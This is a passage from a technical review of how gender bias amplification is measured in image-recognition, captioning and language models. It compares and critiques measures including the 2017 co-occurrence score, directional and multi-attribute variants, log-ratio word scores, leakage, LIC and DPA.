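*Men Also Do Laundry* supports the same explanation with a different test. It grouped MS-COCO images by the size of the person and found that amplification from gender to object was greater when the person took up more of the image, with a correlation of .89. When the person is small, the model has little information about gender to use in predicting the objects.

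### Whether to predict gender at all

Amplification from activity to gender can occur only if a model predicts gender. Wang and Russakovsky argue that very few applications need to predict gender, and that developers should consider removing these predictions. An image-captioning program could use "person" instead of "man" and "woman", which would eliminate this direction of amplification. Researchers would still need to know people's gender, ideally from the people themselves, to check whether it affects the activities a model predicts.

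Efforts to predict gender more accurately can also worsen bias in the other direction, where a model uses gender to predict the rest of the scene. Equalizer, a captioning model from 2018, was designed to choose gendered words more carefully. An earlier model had captioned one photograph as a man selling bananas at a market. Equalizer correctly wrote "woman", but wrongly described her as wearing a red dress and holding an umbrella. Wang and Russakovsky found that in this and several other captions, Equalizer corrected the gender but introduced stereotyped errors about the rest of the scene.

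Some tasks need only the first direction. *BRIDGE the Gap*, the study of automatic scoring, takes a student's status as an English learner from the records, so the model never guesses it. The study measures how much the model widens the gap in high marks between English learners and other students. It shows that this widening is the sum of two errors: the model gives undeserved high marks more often to other students, and it denies deserved high marks more often to learners. High-scoring answers by English learners made up less than 1% of all answers in the study's data, so the model had few examples of them to learn from.

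### Variation between training runs

Two models with the same design, training data and accuracy can differ considerably in bias amplification, because training begins from random values and usually rewards only accuracy. Wang and Russakovsky trained three types of image-recognition network five times each on photographs of celebrities' faces, to predict whether a person looked young or had a big nose. The three types ranked consistently in accuracy, but their confidence intervals for bias amplification overlapped, so the researchers couldn't tell which type amplified bias least. Changing the imbalance in the training data had a clearer effect on bias amplification.

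They therefore recommend reporting confidence intervals from repeated training runs. If a model always gives the same result, researchers can instead resample the test data or split the data into training and test sets differently. Of 48 fairness papers from three leading conferences, 25 gave at least one fairness result without error bars.

### Choosing the reference for text

When a model fills gaps in sentences, the directional formula needs a chosen reference distribution in place of correct labels. Wang and Russakovsky tested the effect of that choice with FitBERT, a program that fills gaps using the language model BERT. They wrote 20 templates like "she was a good [occupation]" and tested 32 occupations. In one direction, they gave FitBERT the pronoun and recorded its probabilities for the occupations. In the other, they gave it the occupation and recorded its probabilities for the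 pronouns.

For occupation → pronoun, the same output produced very different scores depending on the reference distribution:

| Reference distribution | Amplification, occupation → pronoun |
|---|---|
| Equal split between "he" and "she" | .137 ± .023 |
| Equal split between "he", "she" and "they" | .091 ± .015 |
| Co-occurrences in English Wikipedia | .037 ± .031 |
| US labour statistics for 2016 | −.125 ± .003 |

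Only the Wikipedia row comes close to the original meaning of bias amplification, because Wikipedia was part of BERT's training data. The interval for its score reaches almost to zero. The paper acknowledges that the count behind the score is rough, because it pairs "she" with "doctor" in "She went to see the doctor", where "she" refers to the patient. The negative score against labour statistics does not indicate fairness, because FitBERT favoured "he" overall, which increased bias for some occupations and reduced it for others.

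### Combinations of attributes

The directional formula still takes one activity or object at a time, although 78.8% of MS-COCO images have more than one label. *Men Also Do Laundry* gives an example from imSitu of what this can miss. "Unloading" and "indoors" each lean towards men, but photographs of people unloading things indoors lean towards women. The men tend to be unloading packages outdoors, while the women tend to be indoors with laundry or dishes. A model could exaggerate the link between women and unloading indoors without much change in the score for either label alone.

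The paper's multi-attribute measure calculates the 2017 bias score for every combination of labels, then averages the size of the changes:

```
multi-attribute bias amplification =
    (1 / |M|) × Σ | b_output(m, g) − b_train(m, g) |

summing over every pair (m, g) with b_train(m, g) > 1 / |G|
```

M is the set of combinations, including single labels, and m is one of them. The formula takes the absolute value of the difference, so increases and decreases can't cancel out. The paper also reports the variance, which shows whether a few combinations account for most of the change.

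The multi-attribute measure was first tested on the handwritten digits with white corner pixels. This time each pixel appeared equally often with both groups of digits, but certain combinations of pixels did not. The 2017 score and both directional scores were zero, even though for one pair of pixels, a group's share rose from .80 in the training data to .99 in the output. The multi-attribute score was 9.2 percentage points.

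The main experiment used the image collections MS-COCO, imSitu and CelebA. CelebA is a set of celebrity faces, in which hair colour took the place of gender. The researchers repeated images in the training data until each single label was almost evenly divided between the groups. The results are in percentage points. "Signed" results count falls as negative, and "absolute" results count only the size of each change.

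| Collection | Single labels, signed | Single labels, absolute | All combinations, signed | All combinations, absolute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MS-COCO | −1.9 | 5.5 | −16.3 | 21.9 |
| imSitu | 0.3 | 1.3 | −2.4 | 9.4 |
| CelebA | 0.6 | 27.4 | −8.4 | 23.1 |

The paper concludes that balancing single labels is not enough, because models still amplify bias through combinations. The absolute figures for MS-COCO and imSitu, but not CelebA, support the first half of this conclusion, since they show that the output departed from the training data much more for combinations than for single labels.

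The signed figures make the second half less certain because they are negative for combinations in all three collections, which means the falls outweighed the rises. For MS-COCO, a signed mean of −16.3 and an absolute mean of 21.9 imply that rises contributed 2.8 points and falls 19.1. Most of the measured amplification was therefore movement away from the group that dominated in the training data. Some of these falls may have passed an even split and created a bias in the other direction. Others may reflect combinations that appeared with only one gender in the training data, whose score of 1 could only fall. The digit experiment is clearer evidence that models can amplify a combination while each individual label stays balanced.

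The same paper tested existing corrections on the original, unbalanced data and found that some reduced single-label bias but increased the multi-attribute score. On MS-COCO, a method that trains on a selected subset of the images moved the 2017 score from −0.6 to 0.3 points, closer to zero, but raised the multi-attribute score from 14.5 to 17.2. On imSitu, RBA, the 2017 correction, moved the single-label score from 2.5 to −1.4 and slightly reduced the multi-attribute score. But in a directional version of the measure, RBA raised the score for the influence of combinations on predicted gender from 20.6 to 40.7.

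The directional version separates the two kinds of error, but it ignores the sign of each change, so it can't distinguish an increase in bias from a decrease, as Nair, Tokas and Kerner (2025) point out in *A Woman with a Knife or A Knife with a Woman?*. The formula still contains the independence test, but the test no longer affects the result, because Δ and −Δ have the same absolute value.

Dwivedi, Kumar and Kurmi (2025), in *Multi-Attribute Bias Mitigation via Representation Learning*, object that the measure gives rare combinations the same weight as common ones, even though the rare ones' scores depend on very few images. For one of their models on MS-COCO, the multi-attribute score was 7.88 with all combinations and 0.73 without the rarest. They also note that the measure attributes any difference between the training and test data to the model. Their alternative, Scaled Bias Amplification,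 solves this second problem by comparing the model's labels with the correct labels for the test set. It doesn't solve the first, because it divides each difference by the square root of the number of test images, which gives rare attributes more weight than common ones.

The repairs therefore deal with different faults:

| Repair | What it fixes | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Recalibrated cut-off | Overprediction of one gender in general | All three faults in the formula |
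| Directional score | All three faults | Rises and falls can cancel out; it misses combinations |
| Multi-attribute score | Cancelling out; missed combinations | All three faults; it loses the sign, and rare combinations can dominate |
| Directional multi-attribute score | All three faults, cancelling out and missed combinations | It loses the sign, and rare combinations can dominate |

### Balanced data and missing labels

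None of these repairs helps with unlabelled features. Suppose half the cooks in a training set are women and half men, but most of the women wear aprons and most of the men don't. If the labels don't mention aprons, cooking appears balanced. The model can still learn to associate aprons with women, and then label most cooks in aprons as women.

The 2017 formula leaves out items that are balanced in the training data, so if cooking were balanced, it would add nothing to the score whatever the model did. The directional formula has the same problem when it measures activity → gender. For a balanced activity, y is 0 for both genders, and any rise in women's share cancels the equal fall in men's, so a model could label 90% of the cooks as women and still score zero.

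Wang and Russakovsky had to work around this when they used an equal split as the reference for FitBERT. They shifted each occupation's split by one part in ten million towards the gender associated with that occupation in WinoBias, a set of test sentences about stereotyped jobs. The shift was too small to affect the size of the score, but it gave the formula a direction for measuring amplification.

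In text, the missing feature can be any word outside the count. Nair and colleagues give the example of "He has a ball" and "He does not have a ball", which contain the same gender word and object but have opposite meanings. They also built a test from human-written captions for MS-COCO images, with three objects: a bed, a frisbee and an umbrella. Each object appeared in 50 captions with a male pronoun and 50 with a female one, so gender and object were balanced, but the verbs were split unevenly between male and female captions. In the mildest version, 30 of the male captions about beds used a form of "lay" and 20 a form of "sit", and the female captions had the reverse. In the most extreme version, the split was 45 to 5.

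The directional count was .50, which indicates no bias, in every version. A measure based on how well a classifier can guess gender from the rest of the caption rose from .64 to .89 as the verbs became more lopsided.

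## Counting gender associations in generated text

Running text has no labels for activity or gender, so researchers have to choose which words to treat as gendered, how far from those words to count, and how much text to generate. These choices have varied widely, and two studies of models trained on the same newspaper reached opposite results.

### Which words count as gendered

The shortest list of gendered words contains only "he" and "she". *The Pile* (2021), which introduced an 800-gigabyte text collection for training language models, compared how often other words appear in the same sentence as each pronoun. *Assessing Social and Intersectional Biases in Contextualized Word Representations* (2019) also counted forms such as "her" and "hers", and counted "they" separately. Other lists include nouns. Bordia and Bowman list 15 pairs for the Penn Treebank, such as "father" and "mother",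 while *Reducing Gender Bias in Word-Level Language Models with a Gender-Equalizing Loss Function* uses 223 pairs.

A longer list of gendered words yields more co-occurrences, but some of them are doubtful. *decoding-biases* (Sheng, 2023), a set of programs for measuring bias in generated text, uses about 150 words for each gender. "Governor" is on the male list because it is paired with "governess", and "host", "master" and "god" are there for similar reasons. In a news story about a female governor, each mention of her title would therefore count as a male co-occurrence for the words around it.

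Even pronoun counts can be wrong, because some pronouns have other meanings. "He" is also a form of the Spanish verb "to have", and *Are Models Biased on Text without Gender-related Language?* (2024) suggests that stray Spanish in the Pile may inflate the count for "he". In German, "Sie" can mean "she" or a polite "you". In *Unraveling Downstream Gender Bias from Large Language Models* (2023), Wambsganss, Su and colleagues measured bias in German students' reviews of a business plan. They first removed the polite forms, and three German researchers checked the result by hand.

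Researchers must also decide which other words to score. Bordia and Bowman score every word that is neither gendered nor a stop word (a very common word such as "the"), so they include first names. In their results for WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, "Edward" and "Henry" lean towards men and "Katherine" towards women. These names add to the measured bias even though their association with a gender is not a stereotype.

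### How near, and how much text

A gendered word counts as appearing with a target word if it falls within a set window of text around that word. The window can be the sentence, as in *The Pile*, or a fixed number of words. Bordia and Bowman use ten words on each side, and Sheng uses twenty. *Bring Your Own Prompts* (2024), a guide to choosing bias measures, includes a score that counts gendered words anywhere in a response that contains the target word.

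A narrow window mostly captures words closely connected to the target, while a wide one also captures the general topic. In a talk, Bordia and Bowman illustrate this with a passage about "the late doctor's son". A window of ten words on either side of "doctor" includes "son" but not "his father", which comes later in the sentence. As with the Wikipedia counts used with FitBERT, neither window shows whom a gendered word refers to, so "son" would count as a male word near "doctor" even if the doctor were a woman.

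The amount of text matters because most words are rare. *Are Models Biased on Text without Gender-related Language?* found that even in the Pile, only 42.22% of words appear with both "he" and "she". About 24% appear with "he" alone and under 2% with "she" alone, so a study that drops words without both pronouns loses far more words seen only with "he" than words seen only with "she".

Generated samples are far smaller than the Pile. Bordia and Bowman had each model write a million tokens, while *Reducing Gender Bias in Word-Level Language Models with a Gender-Equalizing Loss Function* used 10,000 documents of 500 words, or five million words. Sheng's program lets a model add at most 20 tokens to each opening and cuts the text at the end of the first sentence. In texts this short, a window of 20 words on each side often covers the whole text, including the opening the researcher wrote.

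### The log-ratio score

Bordia and Bowman made an early attempt at the full comparison on text in 2019. They trained separate LSTMs (long short-term memory networks) on the Penn Treebank, WikiText-2 and 1% of the sentences in a collection of CNN and Daily Mail articles. An LSTM is an older design that reads one word at a time and keeps a running summary. Each model generated up to 500 words from each of 2,000 random starting words, sampling each next word according to its probabilities. The measure uses only counts, so it can be applied even though the generated text is barely coherent (one passage begins "she was put on her own machine to raise money").

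The score compares how common a word is around female words with how common it is around male words:

```
P(w|g) = c(w, g) / Σ c(wᵢ, g)        summing over all scored words wᵢ

bias(w) = log [ P(w|f) / P(w|m) ]
```

As in the 2017 formula, c counts co-occurrences, here between the scored word w and any word of gender g (f or m) within the window. The formula above is a corrected version of the printed one, and the reasons are given below. A positive score means the word leans towards women, a negative score means it leans towards men, and zero means it leans towards neither.

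Suppose a text has 1,000 co-occurrences with female words and 2,000 with male words. "Doctor" accounts for 10 of the first group and 40 of the second, so its two probabilities are .01 and .02. Its score is log(.01/.02), or −.69 with natural logarithms. A word with 10 female and 20 male co-occurrences would score zero, because the text has twice as many male co-occurrences overall. The score therefore corrects for base rates, unlike the 2017 share. It also grows without limit as the share for women approaches 1. If both genders are equally common, a share of .66 corresponds to a score of .66, and a share of .84 to a score of 1.66.

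The score has no upper limit, which causes problems with rare words. If a word never appears near a female word, the formula requires the logarithm of zero, which is undefined. Sheng avoids this by adding .01 to every count. But with equal male and female totals, a word that appears once near a male word and never near a female one then gets an absolute score of about 4.6, twice that of a word with 90 male and 10 female co-occurrences. *Reducing Gender Bias in Word-Level Language Models with a Gender-Equalizing Loss Function* scores only words that appear more than 20 times with gendered words. Bordia and Bowman's conference poster lists a form of smoothing, the general name for adjustments like Sheng's, as future work.

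### Dividing by gender frequency twice

The formula printed in Bordia and Bowman's paper has an extra step:

```
P(w|g) = [ c(w, g) / Σ c(wᵢ, g) ]  /  [ c(g) / Σ c(wᵢ) ]
```

The first bracket is the probability defined above. It already corrects for how common each gender is, since a gender with twice as many words in the text has about twice as many co-occurrences. The second bracket is that gender's share of all words, so the formula corrects for gender frequency twice.

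In the example, male words are twice as common as female ones, and the second correction adds log 2, or 0.69, to every score. "Doctor" moves from −0.69 to zero and looks neutral. The word that followed the base rate exactly moves from zero to 0.69 and appears to lean towards women.

Most later versions leave out the second division. Wambsganss and colleagues omit it in their description of GenBit, a tool in Microsoft's Responsible AI toolkit that is based on this score, and reverse the ratio so that a positive score means a lean towards men. Sheng's program also divides only once, as does *Reducing Gender Bias in Word-Level Language Models with a Gender-Equalizing Loss Function*, which uses c(w, g)/c(g). *Bring Your Own Prompts* keeps the second division, and its authors have built the formula into a software library and use it on recent commercial models.

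It is unclear which version produced Bordia and Bowman's own results. The effect would depend on the statistic, since adding the same amount to every word's score changes the average size of the scores but not their spread or the slope of a line fitted through them. The average in *Bring Your Own Prompts* is more vulnerable to this shift because it keeps the plus and minus signs, so leanings towards women and men can cancel out while the shift remains.

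### Two ways of weighting the window

Bordia and Bowman tried windows of 5 to 15 words on each side and settled on ten. In this fixed window, each of the twenty positions has a weight of 5%. They also used what they call an infinite context, in which every gendered word in the text counts, but less the farther away it is. A neighbouring word has a weight of 5%, and each further step multiplies the weight by .95:

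```
weight at distance d = .05 × .95^(d − 1)
```

The weight takes about 14 words to halve, and roughly 60% of the total lies more than ten words from the target. So although the closest words count most individually, this window captures the general topic more than the fixed window does.

The gradual weights made the scores far more extreme for two of the three collections, although Bordia and Bowman had expected them to make the measure more stable. In the Penn Treebank, the average absolute score rose from .83 with the fixed window to 3.81 with the infinite one, which would mean a typical word is about 45 times as strongly associated with one gender as with the other. Very small weights are a likely cause. If "he" is next to a word and the only "she" is 100 words away, the male weight is about 160 times the female weight, and with equal totals the score is about −5. The fixed window would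 leave such a word without a score. The scores for CNN/Daily Mail didn't jump in the same way, and Bordia and Bowman don't explain why.

### What Bordia and Bowman found

The paper summarises each text with the mean absolute bias, the average size of the scores regardless of direction. It then compares the two texts word by word, by fitting a straight line that predicts a word's score in the generated text from its score in the training text:

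```
bias_output(w) = β × bias_train(w) + constant
```

The slope β is meant to measure how strongly the model reproduces the gender associations in its training data. A slope of 1 would mean that differences between words are as large in the output as in the training data. A slope above 1 would mean that the model amplifies these differences, and a negative slope would mean that it reverses them. Bordia and Bowman prefer β to the mean because the mean can't show how the associations of individual words changed.

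The table gives the results for the ordinary models, before any attempt to reduce bias.

| Collection | Window | Mean absolute bias, training → generated | Slope β |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penn Treebank | fixed | .83 → .74 | .40 |
| WikiText-2 | fixed | .80 → .70 | .29 |
| CNN/Daily Mail | fixed | .72 → .51 | .22 |
| Penn Treebank | infinite | 3.81 → 2.23 | .38 |
| WikiText-2 | infinite | 3.70 → 3.48 | .15 |
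| CNN/Daily Mail | infinite | .77 → .43 | .29 |

Every mean fell and every slope is well below 1. Taken at face value, these figures show that the models weakened the associations in their training text. Bordia and Bowman describe their results on amplification only as "mixed". *Reducing Gender Bias in Word-Level Language Models with a Gender-Equalizing Loss Function* cites them as having shown that models amplify bias, but the figures do not support that claim.

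The paper's appendix seems to show the opposite. It lists scores for 120 words from WikiText-2 and CNN/Daily Mail, all of which have a stronger bias in the generated text than in the training text. "Crying" goes from .28 to .70 and "leadership" from −.25 to −.74. "Cooking", the standard example of a female activity in the image studies, is associated with men in the news articles (−.48) and slightly more so in the generated text (−.53). But these words were selected, and they can't be typical, because the means in the table did not rise. Choosing words with high scores in generated text also favours those whose scores are high by chance.

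The pattern of scores suggests that chance plays a large part. Among the 14 female-leaning words listed for WikiText-2, five have the same score in the generated text, .88. Two others score 1.58 and two more 2.27, and each step is almost exactly log 2. Tiny counts would produce this pattern, with one female and one male co-occurrence giving .88, two and one giving 1.58, and four and one giving 2.27. (Equal counts would score above zero because male words are more common in the text overall.) If so, one more "she" near "talent" would have raised its score from .88 to 1.58.

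### Why a slope below 1 does not prove weakening

Noise in the training scores flattens the fitted line. Suppose a rare word appears near male words six times and near female words twice, partly because of which articles happened to be collected. Its score will be strongly male. If a model learns the word's general tendency but not this accident, the word's score in the generated text will be closer to zero. The same happens to words with accidentally female scores, so the line becomes less steep even though the model has copied the real associations.

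If the noise is random, the expected slope is:

```
β = a × V_true / (V_true + V_noise)
```

Here a is the true factor by which the model strengthens or weakens the associations. V_true is the variance (a measure of spread) of the words' true scores, and V_noise is the variance that chance adds to the training scores. If half the variance in the training scores is noise, a model that leaves the associations unchanged (a = 1) has a slope of 0.5. Noise in the generated scores scatters the points around the line but does not flatten it.

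The noise variance of a log ratio is approximately one divided by the female count plus one divided by the male count. For a word with four female and four male co-occurrences, that is 1/4 + 1/4, or 0.5. The training scores for the Penn Treebank have a total variance of 1.00, so if such a word were typical, half of that variance would be noise.

If half the variance were noise, the fixed-window slopes of .40, .29 and .22 would correspond to true factors of .80, .58 and .44, and all three models would still have weakened the associations. If three quarters were noise, the factors would be 1.60, 1.16 and .88, and two of the three models would have amplified them. The published slopes are compatible with either case.

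The spread of the scores suggests considerable noise. Based on the slopes and the published standard deviations, the training scores explain only about 19% of the variance in the generated scores for the Penn Treebank, 12% for WikiText-2 and 9% for CNN/Daily Mail. These figures are rough because Bordia and Bowman removed outliers before fitting the lines. The rest of the variance comes from chance or from associations that the models did not take from the training text. For the Penn Treebank, the spread was almost as wide in the generated text (.91) as in the training text (1.00). A model that copied the training associations faithfully would produce much the same result if about 60% of the variance in each text were noise.

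Noise increases the mean absolute bias. A neutral word expected to co-occur four times with each gender would typically have an absolute score of almost .6 by chance alone. Two texts of different lengths can therefore have different means even if their associations are the same. The means may also cover different words, since some words in the appendix have no score for one of the generated texts.

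Bordia and Bowman do not report a simple check, which would be to split the training text in two and fit the same line between the halves. Neither half was generated by a model, so any slope below 1 must come from noise. If the halves were about as long as the texts in the main comparison, that slope would show what to expect from a model that faithfully reproduced the gender associations in its training text.

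If the training counts are the reference, as in the 2017 measure, a model that ignores accidental associations has produced less bias than its data contained. Weakening a well-established link, such as one based on thousands of sentences, is a different finding, but β combines the two.

The slope is more useful for comparing versions of the same model, since they share the same training scores and therefore the same noise. Bordia and Bowman used it to test a penalty that discourages a model from storing gender in its word embeddings. On WikiText-2, a light penalty reduced the slope from .29 to .20 and hardly affected how well the model predicted text. Stronger penalties did not reduce the slope further, and at one setting it rose to .31.

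### A slip in the word lists

The appendix lists "wife" among the male words and "husband" among the female words for all three collections. In the WikiText-2 list, "wife" is classed as male but capitalized "Wife" is classed as female.

The appendix presents these lists as the pairs used for the penalty. The slip doesn't affect the penalty, because the method derives a gender direction from the differences between paired vectors, and swapping a pair only reverses the sign of its difference. It would affect the counts if they used the same lists, because every "wife" would add a male co-occurrence to the words around it.

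Bordia and Bowman probably didn't use the swapped lists for counting. Their slides show "husband" as male and "wife" as female. The appendix also gives "wife" a bias score of −.92 in WikiText-2, although the definition excludes gendered words from scoring. The score leans towards men, presumably because "wife" often follows "his".

### The opposite result from the same newspaper

*Reducing Gender Bias in Word-Level Language Models with a Gender-Equalizing Loss Function* also trained an LSTM on Daily Mail articles, but found amplification. Its basic score, the average absolute log ratio of male to female co-occurrences, rose from .340 in the training text to .531 in the generated text. A second score, which corrects for how common each gender is, rose from .213 to .282. This smaller increase suggests that part of the rise in the basic score came from a general surplus of male words, which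 were about 1.4 times as common as female words in the generated text.

Several differences between the studies could explain the disagreement. This study used about 8.25 million tokens of training text, an estimated five times as much as Bordia and Bowman's sample, and left out rare words. Both choices reduce the noise that inflates the training score and can make a model appear to weaken bias. But its generated text was shorter than its training text, so some of the increase may be noise. The corrected result is better evidence of amplification than the selected words in Bordia and Bowman's appendix, but it comes from one model and has no error bars.

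### Local news from Latin America

The workshop paper *On the Unintended Social Bias of Training Language Generation Models* (Florez, 2019) reported amplification in models trained on news from Chile, Peru and Mexico. Florez collected up to 20,000 articles from each of three newspapers' websites and tested sequence-to-sequence models, which convert one piece of text into a numerical form and generate another from it. These models contain LSTMs, mentioned above, and both predate the designs behind current chatbots, so the results are mainly of historical interest.

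| Model | Reported amplification |
|---|---|
| Sequence-to-sequence | +.18 |
| Sequence-to-sequence with attention | +.25 |
| With the paper's correction | +.09 |

Attention lets a model give more weight to the most relevant parts of the input when generating each word. The correction adds a memory of words labelled male, female or neither, and the model uses an equal number of entries from each group when generating a word. The correction barely changed how well the model predicted text. All three models had higher amplification scores when the researcher combined news from different countries. For example, with Peruvian news as input and Mexican news as output, the scores were +.25, +.32 and +.17.

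Florez credits the score to Zhao and colleagues, but it does not count words in generated text. It uses the vectors that the model produces for "scientist", "man" and "woman":

```
b(scientist, man) =
    |h(scientist)| × |h(man)|  /  |h(scientist)·h(man) + h(scientist)·h(woman)|
```

Here h is a word's vector, and a dot between two vectors is their dot product, which is larger when they point in similar directions. The formula is apparently meant to replace the 2017 counts with similarities, so that the score is the share of the total similarity due to "man". As printed, though, the numerator multiplies the lengths of the two vectors and ignores their directions, so the scores for "man" and "woman" need not add up to 1. A dot product in the numerator would fix this, but dot products can be negative, so the score could still fall outside the range from 0 to 1.

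The comparison also differs from the 2017 measure. Florez subtracts the score "during training" from the score "during testing", and both scores are defined from the model's vectors. A positive result means that the model associates "scientist" with "man" more strongly on new articles than on the articles it learned from. It doesn't show that the association is stronger than in the articles themselves, or that the model would write "he" more often when describing a scientist.

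## Measuring whole texts instead of single words

The scores for generated text described above measure one word at a time. Stańczak notes that the 2017 measure has the same limit and "would require an extension to be used as a general evaluation metric".

The 2017 formula works for any output that researchers can identify and count, so the limit comes from how they count. For example, if readers sort 1,000 generated stories by whether the main character gives orders or takes them, "gives orders" can replace "cooking" in b(o, g) with no other change to the calculation. In practice, researchers usually search for a target word near a gendered word, because a program can do this for millions of sentences, but that search misses much of what the text means.

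### What a word count misses

Two invented sentences show the problem:

- She became the surgeon and he became the nurse.
- He became the surgeon and she became the nurse.

Both sentences contain the same words, so counting within each sentence assigns half of "surgeon" and half of "nurse" to women in both cases. If a training text contained only the first sentence and a model wrote only the second, the measured amplification would be zero. Negation causes similar errors, as in the earlier pair of sentences about a ball.

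Hirota, Nakashima and Garcia (2022), in *Quantifying Societal Bias Amplification in Image Captioning*, point out that existing measures treat paraphrases such as "cooking" and "making dinner" as different activities. If a model wrote that men were cooking and women were making dinner, women's share of "cooking" would fall to zero, even if it described women cooking as often as before.

Bias can also be spread over many words that each lean only slightly toward one gender. Suppose a text collection has equal numbers of passages about women and men, and ten words each have 55% of their occurrences in passages about women. If the words occur independently of one another within each gender's passages, each word multiplies the odds that a passage is about a woman by .55/.45. A passage containing all ten words then has a .88 probability of being about a woman. If a model raises each word's share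 to .58, mean bias amplification is only .03, but the probability for the whole passage rises to .96.

### Leakage

A classifier can combine many such clues. If it can guess a person's gender from a text in which the gender words are hidden, the rest of the text must differ between women and men. Wang and colleagues call this leakage, an idea they adapted from Elazar and Goldberg's work on removing demographic information from representations of text. They applied it to image labels, in the test of the 2017 correction described earlier. The calculation has four steps:

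1. Corrupt the correct labels at random until they are only as accurate as the model's labels.
2. Train a classifier to guess gender from the corrupted labels, and measure how often it is right on images it has not seen.
3. Train and test a second classifier in the same way on the model's output.
4. Subtract the first success rate from the second.

```
leakage amplification = λ_model(a) − λ_data(a)
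```

Here λ is a classifier's success rate and a is the model's accuracy. The classifiers learn from equal numbers of men and women, so blind guessing is right half the time. Without the first step, an inaccurate model could appear to reduce bias, because naming the wrong objects hides clues about gender.

Leakage repairs two faults in the 2017 measure. It works for models that don't predict gender at all, and it can detect bias in data that look balanced. Wang and colleagues tested both cases on imSitu, the collection of labelled activities, with a model that predicted only the activity:

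| Training data | Gender guessed from correct labels | From corrupted labels | From model output | Amplification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 68.26% | 56.46% | 76.93% | 20.47 points |
| Balanced | 53.99% | 53.20% | 74.83% | 21.63 points |

After the data was balanced, the classifier could hardly guess gender from the correct labels, but it could still guess it from the model's output almost as well as before. Wang and colleagues attribute this to unlabelled features of the images. The 2017 formula could not have detected the effect because it leaves out balanced activities.

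The size of the amplification is less certain, because the two classifiers receive different kinds of input. The one for the data gets a list of yes-or-no labels, while the one for the model gets a numerical score for every possible activity, which contains much more information. For example, a photograph labelled "cooking" might also have a fairly high score for "serving" and a low one for "repairing", and the classifier can use those scores as extra clues. Some of the 20 points may therefore come from the difference in format rather than from amplification.

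Random corruption can also exaggerate amplification. When a model mistakes a fork for a spoon, the wrong label still suggests a kitchen, while a random error is more likely to remove that clue. On MS-COCO, the classifier's success rate was 67.72% with correct labels and 70.46% with the output of a model that didn't predict gender, a rise of 2.7 points. The reported amplification was 9.9 points, so most of it came from the corruption step.

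The results also depend on the classifier. Wang and colleagues varied its size and the amount of training data on MS-COCO, and measured model leakage between 68.5% and 71.0%, which they consider stable. They acknowledge that each result is a lower bound, because a better classifier might find clues that theirs missed. But amplification is the difference between two such results, so it is not a lower bound and would fall if a better classifier found more new clues in the data than in the model's output.

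### Leakage in captions

Hirota and colleagues extended leakage from labels to sentences. Their measure, LIC (Leakage for Image Captioning), compares human captions with a model's captions for the same images. They replace words such as "woman" and "his" with a neutral marker, so "a woman is cooking" no longer states the person's gender. They also replace any word in the human captions that the model never uses, because people have larger vocabularies. They then train one classifier on each set of captions.

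LIC takes account of the classifier's confidence as well as its success:

```
LIC_M = average over the model's captions of:
            the classifier's confidence, if it guesses the gender correctly
            0, if it guesses wrongly

LIC_D = the same average for the human captions

LIC = LIC_M − LIC_D
```

If captions contain no clues to gender, the classifier is right half the time with a confidence of .5, so the average score is .25. Hirota and colleagues multiply the scores by 100, which makes this baseline 25.

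They tested nine captioning models on MS-COCO images. With an LSTM as the encoder (the part of the classifier that turns a caption into numbers), all nine amplified gender bias. Equalizer, the method for choosing gendered words more carefully, reduced the share of captions with the wrong gender from 12.9% to 7.7% and the 2017 score from 6.07 to 5.08, but it raised LIC from 7.2 to 11.8, the highest of the nine models. This fits Wang and Russakovsky's observation that Equalizer often corrected the gender but added stereotyped details about the rest of the scene.

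A high score doesn't always indicate a stereotype. LIC assumes that unbiased captions would describe women and men the same way, so an accurate mention of a beard would add to the score. Comparing the score with that of human captions for the same images partly corrects for this, because people would often mention the beard too.

The amount of amplification depended heavily on the encoder. The table compares the LSTM with BERT, which Hirota and colleagues used both unchanged and fine-tuned (further trained for this task). NIC+ is the captioning model that Equalizer was added to.

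| Captioning model | LIC with LSTM | With unchanged BERT | With fine-tuned BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIC | 3.7 | 1.9 | −0.8 |
| SAT | 5.1 | 2.9 | 0.3 |
| OSCAR | 9.2 | 7.0 | 4.9 |
| NIC+ | 7.2 | 5.4 | 1.8 |
| NIC+ with Equalizer | 11.8 | 8.6 | 7.3 |

Hirota and colleagues call LIC robust because NIC always had the lowest score and Equalizer the highest. That consistent ranking supports using LIC to compare models, but it is weaker evidence that every model amplifies bias, since NIC's score changed sign and SAT's fell almost to zero.

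The two parts of NIC's score show why. Switching from the LSTM to fine-tuned BERT raised the score for NIC's captions from 43.2 to 47.2, but it raised the score for human captions by more, from 39.5 to 48.0. The stronger classifier evidently found many clues in the human captions that the LSTM had missed. People write more varied sentences than captioning models do, so the clues in their captions may be harder to learn from a few thousand examples. A weak classifier can therefore make a model appear to amplify bias when the model's captions are only more repetitive.

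In another experiment, Hirota and colleagues tested where the bias came from by hiding both the person and the object most closely linked to gender, then asking OSCAR to caption the images. The score for its captions fell from 48.5 to 39.0, still well above 25. They conclude that the part of the model that produces language is a major source of bias. But the rest of the scene could also explain the score, because a sports field or kitchen can suggest a gender even without the person. The score is also close to the 39.3 for human captions, so it doesn't show that OSCAR added bias of its own when captioning these images.

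### Adding direction

Neither leakage nor LIC separates the influence of gender on activities from the influence of activities on gender, as the directional count does. Tokas, Nair and Kerner (2024), in *DPA*, combined that distinction with a classifier. Their measure, Directional Predictability Amplification, starts from a correct label and tests how well a classifier can guess the other label:

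```
DPA = (Ψ_model − Ψ_data) / (Ψ_model + Ψ_data)

gender → activity:   start from the true gender and guess the activity label
activity → gender:   start from the true activity and guess the gender label
```

Ψ measures how well the classifier guesses labels, using the model's output for Ψ_model and the correct labels for Ψ_data. As in the leakage calculation, the researchers first corrupt the correct labels to match the model's accuracy.

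Dividing by the sum keeps the result between −1 and 1 and makes the change relative. If Ψ rises from 0 to .05, DPA is 1. If it rises from .90 to .95, DPA is about .03. Simple subtraction gives .05 in both cases. Tokas and colleagues consider the first case more serious because the model has introduced bias where there was none. But a rise from 0 to .001 would also score 1, so the maximum score can reflect a very small change.

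They tested DPA on a balanced selection of MS-COCO images, gradually hiding more of each person so that models had to rely on the background to predict gender. The table gives results for one image-recognition model, with the directional measures showing the influence of objects on predicted gender:

| Images | Directional count | Leakage amplification | DPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 0 | .0006 | .0230 |
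| Person partly hidden | 0 | .0028 | .0280 |
| Person's outline fully hidden | 0 | .0020 | .0380 |
| Whole rectangle around the person hidden | 0 | .0019 | .1039 |

Only DPA rose at every step. A separate analysis of which pixels affected the model's predictions supports this result, since the background's share rose from 45.7% to 49.3%. In some images, the model relied on skis and ski poles, which the labels in this selection didn't include.

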